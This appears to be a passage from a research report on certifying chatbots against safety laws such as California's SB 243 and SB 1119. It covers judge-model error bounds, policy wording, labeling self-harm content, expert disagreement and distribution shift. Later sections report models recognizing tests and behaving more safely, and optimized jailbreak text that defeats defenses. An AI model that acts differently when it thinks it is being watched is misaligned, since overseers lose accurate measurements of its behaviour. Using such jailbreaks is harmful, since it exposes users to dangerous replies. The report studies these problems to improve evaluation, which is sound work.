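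On that dataset, BeaverTails, the best certificates for the five guardrail models give upper bounds of 17% to 23% on their error rates, at 95% confidence. The dataset has so many examples that the penalty for an 80-bit file is tiny. Most of each bound therefore comes from mistakes the models actually made, and a better formula would hardly lower it.

This kind of bound is hard to use in a compliance certificate. If the judge is wrong about at most 17% of outputs, the true failure rate can differ from the flag rate by up to 17 percentage points, so a chatbot that the judge never flagged could still fail on up to 17% of outputs.

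Even a very low bound wouldn't be enough, because it covers misses and false alarms together. If 0.1% of a chatbot's conversations contained violations, a judge that called every conversation safe would be wrong only 0.1% of the time, yet it would miss every violation. The certificate also applies only while the chatbot, its settings, its system prompt and the mix of user prompts stay the same. If any of these changes, the testers have to recalculate it.

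### Judges that react to the wording of a policy

A judge usually receives a written policy along with the output it has to label. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when the policy's wording changes but its meaning doesn't.

Weng and colleagues used 500 records of AI agents carrying out tasks, from two public datasets. In one dataset, each record has a strict and a lenient human label. They called a record clear if the two labels agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, and drew 150 of each kind. They then reworded a safety policy in three ways without changing its meaning: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, and moving the exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators all had to agree that each new version meant the same as the original.

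To separate the effect of wording from random variation, the researchers ran each judge three times on the original policy and subtracted the rate at which its verdicts changed between those runs.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed on a rerun | Extra changes, new sentence structure | Extra changes, moved exceptions | Extra changes, all three rewordings | Share of all flips that were on clear cases after a meaning-preserving rewording |
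|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 31% |

The abstract reports that rewording flips up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond chance. That is DeepSeek's figure when the exceptions moved, and Gemini's 10.4% is higher. Gemini also often returned answers that the researchers' software couldn't read, and counting those as flips would raise its overall figure from 7.6% to 26.6%.

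In the last column, DeepSeek's 43% is the share of its flips that were on clear cases. Those flips are a much smaller share of all its verdicts. Weng and colleagues treat the range of 18–43% for the four smaller judges as an upper limit, because moving an exception to the front might change which rule seems most important. Without that rewording, the range is 15–34%.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the one frontier-scale judge in the study, changed its verdicts no more often after the policy was reworded than on a rerun with the same wording. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", because 31% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases. The judge is inconsistent on those cases, but random variation probably explains most of the changes, since rewording the policy didn't make them more frequent.

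In Weng and colleagues' results, switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. For every judge, this was more than three times the effect of any rewording that kept the meaning. They also conclude that judges react about equally strongly to meaningful and meaningless changes, which seems inconsistent with these results.

### Whether human labels solve the wording problem

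Calibration on human labels largely solves this problem for a single certificate if the operator fixes the judge, its settings and the exact text of the policy beforehand. If the policy's wording makes the judge too strict, the measured false positive rate (FPR) includes the resulting false alarms. The measured rates also include random changes between runs, because Feng and colleagues' test treats the judge's verdict as partly random.

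The calibration stops being valid if someone edits the policy afterwards. Suppose a new wording lowers the operator's FPR from 1% to 0.9% and leaves the TPR at 90%. A chatbot with violations in 0.2% of its conversations, twice the tolerated rate, would then have a flag rate of 1.078%. This is below the old limit of 1.089%, so the chatbot would pass if there were enough labels to make the margin very small. The FPR changed by only a tenth of a percentage point in this example, and several of the effects that Weng and colleagues measured are dozens of times larger.

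Rewriting a judge's prompt may not make the judge more accurate either. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied when 13 language models refuse requests. Every model was more inclined to refuse when told to refuse harmful requests than when told to answer. The models' ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones changed much less across the prompts tested. If judges behave the same way, a stricter prompt will catch more violations but also raise more false alarms, which is a bad tradeoff when violations are rare.

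An operator may still want to try several wordings of the judge's prompt and keep the best. But if it chooses using the certificate's own human labels, the chosen wording tends to look better than it is (the winner's curse). Feng and colleagues advise choosing the judge on separate data or correcting for the number of judges tried. With a Bonferroni correction for ten wordings, the chatbot example would need about 83,000 human labels instead of 34,000.

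## Turning a legal or policy category into a measurable label

Two careful reviewers can agree on what a chatbot's reply says and still disagree about whether it is "self-harm content", so we can no longer assume, as we have so far, that every conversation has one correct label. Because a certificate's bound is calculated from label counts, whoever defines the label influences the bound.

### Flags, violations, illegality and harm

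People use "unsafe output" to mean four different things. A flag is a verdict from a classifier or another judge. A violation is an output that breaks a usage policy. Illegality means someone broke the law, and harm means someone got hurt. A flag can occur without a violation, a violation without illegality, and illegality without harm.

| What happens | Flag | Violation | Illegality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
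| The chatbot gives a suicidal user a hotline number, and a guardrail model reacts to the word "suicide" | Yes | No | No | No |
| The chatbot flirts with an adult, which the operator's policy forbids | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| The chatbot tells a child that it is human, and the operator has done nothing to prevent this. The child doesn't believe it | Perhaps | Depends on the policy | Yes, from July 2027 | No |
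| The chatbot answers a desperate user with a polite, generic reply and a hotline number. The user closes the chat and gives up on getting help | No | No | No | Yes |

The third row comes from SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law. The enacted text on GovBuddy requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is human. The operator breaks the law by failing to take those measures, so the chatbot's claim isn't illegal on its own. The law also separates illegality from harm, because certain public prosecutors can sue to enforce it, while a child can sue only after suffering actual harm.

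Tests of outputs can't measure harm directly. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes harm from a "hazard", which it defines as a source or situation with the potential for harm. A reviewer can identify a hazard by reading a conversation, but counting harms would require finding out what happened to the user afterwards.

Some harmful outputs also break no criminal law. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) asked five models with public weights to help with seven kinds of wrongdoing. The models gave substantive help in 14.7% of responses about human trafficking and 85.7% of responses about surveillance. Bugaud lists surveillance as having no dedicated criminal statute or enforcement agency, so a certificate that covered only criminal conduct would have left out the area where these models helped most often.

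### Open texture and facts outside the text

Legal terms have what philosophers of law call open texture, meaning that their central cases are clear but nobody can settle every borderline case in advance. H. L. A. Hart's example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly bans cars, but its wording doesn't settle whether it bans roller skates. A court can decide that question when a case arises, partly by considering the rule's purpose. Reviewers who have to label 3,000 conversations this month need instructions before a court has ruled, so those instructions are partly a guess about what a court would decide.

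Even a clear category can depend on facts that don't appear in the conversation. Under SB 1119, an operator must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a user, but only if the user is under 18. The operator must also take such measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose a child's illness, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and regulated as a medical device. The user's intent can matter too. A novelist and a person planning suicide might ask the same question about an overdose and get the same answer, but that answer would be far more dangerous for the person planning suicide.

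An operator can give reviewers some of these facts. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that when someone opens an app, California's age rules require the developer to request a signal giving the user's age bracket. A developer who receives the signal is deemed to know the user's age range. If someone uses the chatbot through a web browser, there may be no signal, and the operator then has to determine their age another way. Draft regulations would not let the operator simply ask. Reviewers of web conversations may therefore rely on an age estimate that is sometimes wrong.

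SB 1119 also lets operators avoid the question by giving every user the main protections meant for children. Testers can do something similar by labeling every conversation as if the user were a child. Any upper bound they get on the share of all conversations that are violations will also hold for the share that are violations with actual children, because those are a subset of the violations counted. But testers will also count harmless conversations, such as flirting with adults, so a chatbot that deserves to pass may fail.

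### Supportive talk about suicide

This broad approach works badly for the chatbot operator's certificate. SB 243 does not define "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* paraphrases it as content "related to" suicidal ideation or self-harm. Another section of SB 243 requires operators to report their protocols for prohibiting a chatbot response "about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Taken literally, either "related to" or "about" would cover a supportive conversation.

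Clinicians want chatbots to have such conversations. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) uses a codebook with five elements of an appropriate reply to someone at high risk. The reply should

1. name the specific danger, instead of using vague language or only listing a helpline,
2. show empathy or concern,
3. encourage the person to seek support from others,
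4. provide a specific resource, such as a crisis hotline, and
5. invite the person to keep talking about it.

A reply with all five elements has to be about suicide. SB 243 itself requires operators to refer such users to a crisis service, so a court would probably reject a reading that treated the referral as forbidden content. But many other cases are uncertain. A chatbot might ask about the details of a user's plan to judge how urgent the danger is, say that it understands why the user wants to die, or help write a suicide scene for a novel.

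The history of the law doesn't settle these cases. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* describes a draft in which the duty concerned what users express. The final law concerns what the chatbot produces, but it doesn't specify which replies count. SB 1119 is narrower, since it covers statements to children that promote suicide or self-harm, or encourage it "as defined by widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines". An operator could argue that SB 243 should have the same limit because the two laws share a purpose. An injured user's lawyer could reply that the legislature knew how to write "encouraging" and didn't write it in SB 243.

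The choice of reading can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose that 30 of the operator's 3,000 conversations are with people in crisis, the chatbot answers all of them supportively, and the reviewers make no mistakes. The bound is 0.1% if only encouragement counts, since there are no violations, and about 1.4% if any discussion of suicide counts, since there are then 30.

The broad reading would also reward bad behavior. A chatbot that ended the conversation whenever a user mentioned suicide would get a perfect score, even though its replies contained none of the codebook's five elements.

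### From a concept to a count

Social scientists have long had to measure things that people define differently, such as poverty or democracy. They ask whether a measurement has construct validity, meaning that it captures the intended concept. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of this kind. The earlier *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) divides measurement into four levels.

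| Level | In the chatbot example |
|---|---|
| Background concept: the broad idea, with all its meanings | "Suicide or self-harm content", as legislators, clinicians and users understand it |
| Systematized concept: an explicit definition | For example, "a reply that encourages suicide or self-harm, or explains a method" |
| Measurement instrument | The reviewers' instructions, or a judge model and its prompt |
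| Measurements | The labels on the 3,000 conversations |

They observe that people in machine learning seem to go straight from the broad idea to the instrument. In a compliance test, skipping the definition leaves a legal decision hidden in a prompt. If the operator writes down its definition first, a lawyer, clinician or regulator can object to it without knowing anything about language models. The definition won't remove the open texture, because people can still disagree about what "encourages" means, but they can argue about one sentence instead of 3,000 labels.

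Testers can then check whether the labels follow the definition. For example, they could give reviewers supportive replies that use the word "suicide" and harmful replies that avoid it. If the reviewers mark the first group as harmful and the second as harmless, they are probably labeling replies by whether the word appears.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications that criticize benchmarks and finds that construct validity is a recurring problem. It cites evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capabilities. A company could therefore raise its safety score by making its model more capable, even if the model became no safer.

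### Categories taken from laws and policies

Researchers can take risk categories from existing rules instead of inventing them. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* did this with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The researchers went through every line by hand and extracted each risk that the documents named. They found 314 specific risks, which they grouped into 45 broader categories.

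The grouping makes policies easier to compare but can drop the conditions that determine whether something is forbidden. One company policy banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice "without review by a qualified professional", while another banned the unlicensed practice of a profession. *AIR 2024* treats both as covering advice in regulated fields. Labeling a reply "medical advice" records its topic, but not whether a professional reviewed it or whether giving it requires a license.

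A category in the taxonomy also isn't necessarily illegal everywhere, or even harmful. Some company policies ban "subverting state power", and *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* describes Chinese regulators' enforcement of such bans as censorship. Conversely, government rules in 2024 were often too general to mention self-harm, although company policies did. In 2025, California passed SB 243, which addresses self-harm.

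*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the taxonomy into a benchmark of 5,694 prompts. It also compared three earlier benchmarks with the taxonomy's 45 broader categories. SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older benchmarks, covered 32, HEx-PHI covered 23 and HarmBench covered 12. None of the three covered automated decisions, such as who gets a loan, or nonconsensual nudity. A good score on any of them would therefore be no evidence of compliance with the EU's new ban on intimate images of people who haven't consented.

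A benchmark can cover a category without testing it thoroughly. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts for each of its 314 risks, and most of these are variations on five to ten originals, reworded in an uncommon dialect or with an appeal to authority. Even if the 18 prompts were independent random draws from real use, and a model handled all of them safely, the upper bound on its failure rate for that risk would be 15%.

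AIR-Bench also measures refusal, which is different from legality and harm. A response scores 1 if the model refuses, 0.5 if the response is ambiguous, and 0 if the model helps, even with a disclaimer. One prompt asks the model to decide whether a bank customer qualifies for a loan. A model that decides scores 0, although the EU AI Act allows AI credit scoring if the system meets the requirements for high-risk uses. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal.

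One study's labeling results support writing a separate definition for each category. Its judge model received a different prompt for each risk and agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An earlier benchmark that used one prompt for everything had a kappa of 0.69. The two figures come from different tests, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

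Results for the specific risks also exposed weaknesses that a category average would hide. Within the category for suicide and self-injury, models were generally less likely to refuse requests about cutting than requests about suicide or eating disorders.

The first version of the MLCommons benchmark, from 2024, defined 13 categories of hazard but had tests for only seven. Vidgen and colleagues warned against using it to assess a system's safety. One useful idea was to handle facts about the user by writing prompts for typical, malicious and vulnerable users. But the benchmark covered only adults chatting in English, so its results wouldn't apply to the children that SB 1119 protects.

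### Comparing benchmarks with EU duties

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists abilities and tendencies that providers should consider when assessing systemic risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by which of these they test, after checking the model's labels against human labels on a sample. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) and 31.2% tested whether performance was reliable. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

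This is good evidence that a provider can't show compliance using popular benchmarks alone, but weaker evidence about safety testing in general, because the questions came from only six benchmarks. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplied 59% of them and wasn't designed to detect whether a model would escape from its developers. Prandi and colleagues left out specialized tests of dangerous abilities, which developers and government institutes run separately.

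The labels are also open to dispute. A labeler could attribute a wrong answer to a history question to hallucination, unreliability or ignorance, and the study's headline percentages depend on that choice.

### How common self-harm conversations are

The definition also affects estimates of how often the subject comes up. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts this at about 1.2 million people a week, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

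OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. One of the two estimates counts users and the other counts messages, and they differ in which signs qualify. Neither matches the trigger for a referral under SB 243, which is that a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

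These estimates describe what users express, not how often ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI reports that an update reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its desired behavior by an estimated 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. The drop could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. OpenAI also reports that the updated model behaved as desired in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations, up from 77%. It chose those conversations because models were likely to fail them, so the remaining 9% doesn't apply to ordinary use. "Desired behavior" is OpenAI's own standard, so these failures are violations of company policy, not of a law.

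The 0.15% figure is still useful for planning a test. If the operator's users resembled ChatGPT's, the operator would have to screen about two million of them for a week to find 2,995 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

### When experts disagree

Asking experts may not settle unclear cases, because experts can disagree about compliance. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement for the EU AI Act. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, and three people with legal training scored how likely each one was to comply with a given article, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *AIReg-Bench* describes this as moderate, but too low for strong conclusions.

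In the most extreme case, the three experts gave a credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5 for its risk management. Much of the disagreement came from two of the six annotators, one consistently strict and the other consistently lenient. Without them, agreement would have been 0.786. Some annotators were still law students, and all were scoring documents, so we can't infer from this result how well lawyers would agree about a chatbot's replies.

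Privacy law has a similar problem. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (Brackin, 2026) cites 2015 work by Reidenberg and colleagues showing that even privacy experts disagree about what privacy policies mean. In a widely used set of 115 labeled policies, three law students annotated the text independently, so later researchers can at least see where they differed.

The disagreement can be worse for responses about mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses concerning ADHD.

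The psychiatrists were careful but applied different standards. One scale covered whether the chatbot was clear about its limits. In 96% of the cases where one psychiatrist gave a response 4 on this scale, another gave it 2. In interviews, the stricter one wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. More training wouldn't resolve this disagreement, but a law can resolve part of it. Whichever psychiatrist is right, SB 1119 will require operators to remind children periodically that they are talking to an AI.

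The study is less informative about how often experts would disagree on a violation. Reliability can be low because raters disagree or because the responses were all of similar quality. The harm ratings are also unclear, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats high harm scores as signs of more harm. The strictest psychiatrist's average of 4.73 for severity could therefore mean that the responses were nearly harmless or very dangerous.

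OpenAI asked clinicians whether responses were desirable or undesirable, which is closer to what a certifier needs to know. The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. If the operator's reviewers disagreed as often about the 30 conversations with people in crisis, seven to nine of those conversations would be in dispute. That is 0.2–0.3% of the whole sample, more than the 0.1% the operator wants to certify.

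Percentages like these can also make agreement look better than it is. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model's verdicts on 100 counseling dialogues matched those of two experts 78–87% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.33–0.39. This can happen when most cases get the same label. If two people each labeled a random 90% of dialogues harmful, they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

### Counting disputed conversations

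Suppose three clinicians review the operator's 3,000 conversations. They agree that 2,992 contain no violation but disagree about each of the other eight.

The operator could publish two bounds. A lenient count includes only the conversations that all three clinicians call violations. There are none, which gives a bound of 0.1%. A strict count includes any conversation that at least one clinician calls a violation. There are eight, which gives a bound of about 0.48%. If the tolerated rate were 1%, the chatbot would pass on either count and nobody would have to settle the dispute. If it were 0.2%, the result would depend on which count the authority accepted. The strict count also tends to grow as reviewers are added, and one reviewer with an unusual standard can determine it. In Jafari and colleagues' study, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 for clarity about limits.

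A majority vote produces a single label for each conversation, which is simpler to use in a certificate, but the label depends on who sits on the panel. Suppose 60% of all clinicians would call a certain kind of reply a violation. A random panel of three would still clear it 35% of the time. If the disagreement comes from clinicians' general approach, a panel that clears one such reply will clear nearly all of them, so adding conversations won't average out the error. An operator that chose its own panel could also pick clinicians who shared its view. Jafari and colleagues add that averaging experts' ratings can produce a standard that none of them holds.

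They recommend keeping the disagreement in the data. The operator could record the share of clinicians who see a violation, so that a conversation with one vote out of three counts as a third of a violation. This preserves more information but makes the result harder to interpret. An average of 0.1% could mean that, out of 3,000 conversations, all the clinicians saw a violation in three, or that only one in three clinicians saw a violation in nine. A court has to decide whether an operator broke the law and can't return a partial verdict. The exact formula for counting failures also no longer applies, so the operator would need a bound for graded losses, such as Hoeffding's, which is much looser.

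Another option is to ask reviewers only about facts, such as whether a reply explained a method, presented suicide as reasonable, or left out the hotline. An authority, if one is willing, could then decide which combinations count as violations. If a court later disagreed with that decision, the operator could recount the violations without anyone rereading the conversations. This should remove many disputes, but not all, because whether a reply "presents suicide as reasonable" is partly a matter of judgment.

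### Weighting violations by severity

With a yes-or-no label, a clumsy remark can count the same as detailed instructions for suicide. Testers can instead grade each output, but then someone has to choose the grade at which it counts as a violation. Bugaud had a judge model score how much harmful guidance each response gave, from 1 to 5, and calculated the failure rate at three cutoffs.

| Kind of request | Score of 2 or more | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
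|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 45.3% | 21.7% | 3.3% |
| Environmental crime | 34.0% | 24.7% | 0.7% |
| Surveillance | 88.0% | 85.7% | 56.7% |

The responses are the same in every column, yet the failure rate for corruption is almost 14 times as high at the lowest cutoff as at the highest. The models fail more often on corruption than on environmental crime at the lowest and highest cutoffs, and slightly less often at the middle one, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Surveillance has the highest failure rate at all three cutoffs. Bugaud used the middle cutoff for the main results and published the others, so readers can apply their own standard.

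Raters may agree more easily on a high cutoff. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared a model's ratings of chatbot replies with clinicians' ratings, using grades that included "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and "high potential for harm". In 8.4% of 1,350 comparisons, one rating was "high potential for harm" and the other was better. OpenAI found much more disagreement among clinicians about what was desirable, though the two studies used different replies and different raters. But if only the worst grade counts, the certificate will not cover other bad replies.

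To avoid choosing a cutoff, testers could give each grade a weight and bound the average. The weights then determine how many mild violations equal one severe one, and the average can improve while the chatbot gets more dangerous. Suppose a mild violation counts as 0.1 and a severe one as 1. In January, reviewers find 30 mild violations, for a total of 3. In February, they find 10 mild ones and one set of instructions for suicide, for a total of 2, which is a third lower than in January.

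Courts also consider severity, for instance when they award actual damages under SB 243, but they do so after the harm has happened. Testers who set weights in advance have to guess what those damages would be.

Separate bounds for each grade would have revealed the change in February. A regulator could then require a much lower rate for instructions than for clumsy remarks. The operator would have to correct for testing several grades and use a far larger sample for the worst one. To show that at most one conversation in 100,000 contains instructions for suicide, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 conversations and find none that do.

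## Whether the tested conditions match real use, attacks and later versions

A certificate applies only to cases like the ones in the test. The formulas for the bound assume that test cases and cases in use come from the same distribution. The chatbot operator meets this condition for October if it draws its 3,000 conversations at random from October's traffic. Anyone who relies on the certificate in December assumes that nothing relevant has changed since October.

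A small mismatch can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose a share s of real conversations are of a kind that the test left out. In the worst case the chatbot fails in all of them, so its failure rate in use could be as high as

(1 − s)u + s

where u is the certified bound. If the test left out 1% of real conversations, a bound of 0.1% supports a limit of only 1.1%. Reviewing ten times as many conversations would lower that limit to 1.01%.

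The problem is milder if the test covered every kind of conversation but in the wrong proportions. If no kind is more than three times as common in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most three times the bound. For example, if a disaster raised conversations with people in crisis from 1% of traffic to 3%, an operator with a bound of 0.1% could still claim a limit of 0.3%, as long as the chatbot stayed the same.

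### Test prompts that differ from real ones

Safety benchmarks are especially prone to this mismatch, because researchers write the prompts. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that regulatory approval based on benchmarks "will falsely certify unsafe systems". They contrast AI models with cars. Engineers understand the physical causes of crash damage, so they know that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a safe reply to one prompt doesn't guarantee a safe reply to a slightly different one.

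Small changes in wording can change a model's safety score. Researchers generated 20 versions of each of 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, changing details such as the opening sentence, punctuation or capital letters but not the request itself. They sent all of them to 11 models with public weights and had GPT-4o-mini judge the 35,200 replies. For most models, the safety score differed by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20. Llama 3 8B refused a question about suicide in one wording but listed methods in another.

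These figures are differences between average scores, and most of the models were small, although Levy and Perl describe the figures as the rate at which leading models switch between refusing and complying. Two wordings can have the same average score while producing different replies to many individual requests, so models may switch more often than the figures suggest. But the figures use the gap between the best and worst of 20 wordings, which tends to be larger when more wordings are tested, and the judge's errors add to it.

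Their argument is weaker against random sampling. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote without a theory of why people vote as they do. Similarly, a random sample of real conversations includes users' wordings in the proportions in which they use them. Stanovsky and colleagues seem to accept this, since they propose human oversight with audits of real-world outputs for high-risk uses. Their objection still applies to tests before release, when there is no real use to sample.

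The UK AI Security Institute found that wording also matters when people write the questions. It tested whether 17 text models and 6 speech models disclose that they are AI, which is relevant to SB 1119's rule on chatbots that claim to be human. When users asked directly, disclosure rates among the text models ranged from 8% to 92%. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. It also found that only 31% of people asked about identity directly in ambiguous situations. A test made up of direct questions would therefore miss most of the ways the subject comes up.

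Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a fixed benchmark also loses value over time, as models master its easier questions and its questions leak into training data. A certifier can avoid both problems by drawing a new sample for each test.

### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer that already has users can test a new model on their conversations. OpenAI describes this method, which it calls deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The developer takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply from each and has the new model write another. It then counts undesired behavior in the new replies to forecast how often it will occur in use. After release, the developer can check the forecast by repeating the count on real traffic.

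*OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the forecasts beat two simpler methods most clearly for behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. One method used deliberately difficult prompts, and the other assumed that the new model would fail as often as the old one. Across all behaviors the results were more mixed, especially against the assumption of no change. This is a limited problem for certifiers, who mainly need a forecast when something has changed.

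Replaying past conversations makes the test more like real use, but not identical to it. The new model writes one reply to a conversation that the old model helped to shape. If the new model had handled the earlier turns differently, the user would have written something else, so the method measures failures per reply better than failures per conversation.

A company launching its first chatbot has no past conversations to replay, and a company opening its chatbot to children has only conversations with other kinds of users. Outside auditors usually can't see private traffic at all. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public collections of conversations could be used instead.

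### Models that recognize tests

A realistic prompt can still give a misleading result if the model recognizes the test and behaves better as a result. Suppose the operator's chatbot recognizes 80% of test conversations and never produces self-harm content in those. If it fails in 0.5% of the conversations it takes to be real, its measured failure rate will be only 0.1%. If it recognizes every test, the measured rate will be zero however often it fails with users.

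*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether a transcript came from a benchmark or a deployed product. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest, with 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, 87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83% for GPT-5.4.

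Some of this may reflect the style of the transcripts. The identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed, and every model rated the transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. The study also measured recognition only by asking the models about it. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked, assuming the models answer honestly.

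Whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is less clear. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' own values bias their answers, provides some of the more direct evidence. It repeated a main experiment with a note telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation, and the note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. But most models showed few signs of suspecting a test without the note, so the experiment shows how models behave once they believe they are being tested, not how often they come to believe it.

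*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Aranguri and Bloom found that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that such remarks have little effect on what reasoning models do. The remarks could accompany safer behavior without causing it, because the prompts that look most like tests may also be the most obviously harmful ones, which a model would refuse anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that whether models detect a test and whether they behave differently in one can diverge substantially.

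Even if a model never mentions a test, a tester can't rule out that it recognizes one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public weights and found that all of them distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal activity. Models also mention tests more than they used to. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does so significantly more than the company's earlier models.

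In 2025, Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios because the model often recognized them as tests, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a more recent case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

Test results can depend on who the model infers the user to be. *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) found that some models behave differently when they infer that the user is a known AI researcher or works for certain AI organizations. They can, for instance, become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, which would make a test overstate the failure rate. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on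 average. An auditor can reduce them by testing from ordinary accounts.

The chatbot operator largely avoids these problems because its 3,000 conversations were recorded during real use, not testing. Deployment simulation comes close to real use. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation* reports that GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluation, compared with nearly 100% for traditional tests such as SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks. A certifier that has to use artificial prompts could at least publish how often the model labels them as a test, as Li and colleagues recommend.

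### Attackers choose their inputs

A bound on the average failure rate assumes that nobody is looking for the failures. Suppose the chatbot is certified to fail in at most 0.1% of conversations, and it fails in 0.05% of ordinary ones. Someone then posts a prompt online that gets a harmful reply half the time, and 2,000 of the next day's million conversations use it. These add 1,000 failures to the usual 500. The failure rate rises to 0.15%, which is above the bound, even though the chatbot hasn't changed and the certificate was correct when the operator issued it.

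The operator could also test attacks directly, but the result would depend on how much its testers know about the system's defenses. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked three small models with 50 harmful requests, adding text that a computer search had optimized to get an answer. With each of four common defenses, Llama 3 8B refused 98–100% of the requests when they optimized the text without access to the defense, and 0% when they optimized it against the complete defended system. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list, so some of the other replies may not have been harmful.

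Defenses that randomly alter the prompt did better, with refusal rates of 62–88% against the stronger attack. Chen and colleagues don't take this as proof of safety, because randomness makes it harder to find a successful attack even when one exists. A failed attack shows only that this attacker didn't succeed with this method and this much computing time.

### Guarantees against every small edit

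A worst-case certificate covers all attacks of a defined kind, including ones that nobody has tried. Chen and colleagues calculated such certificates for detectors that flag harmful requests. One version works as follows:

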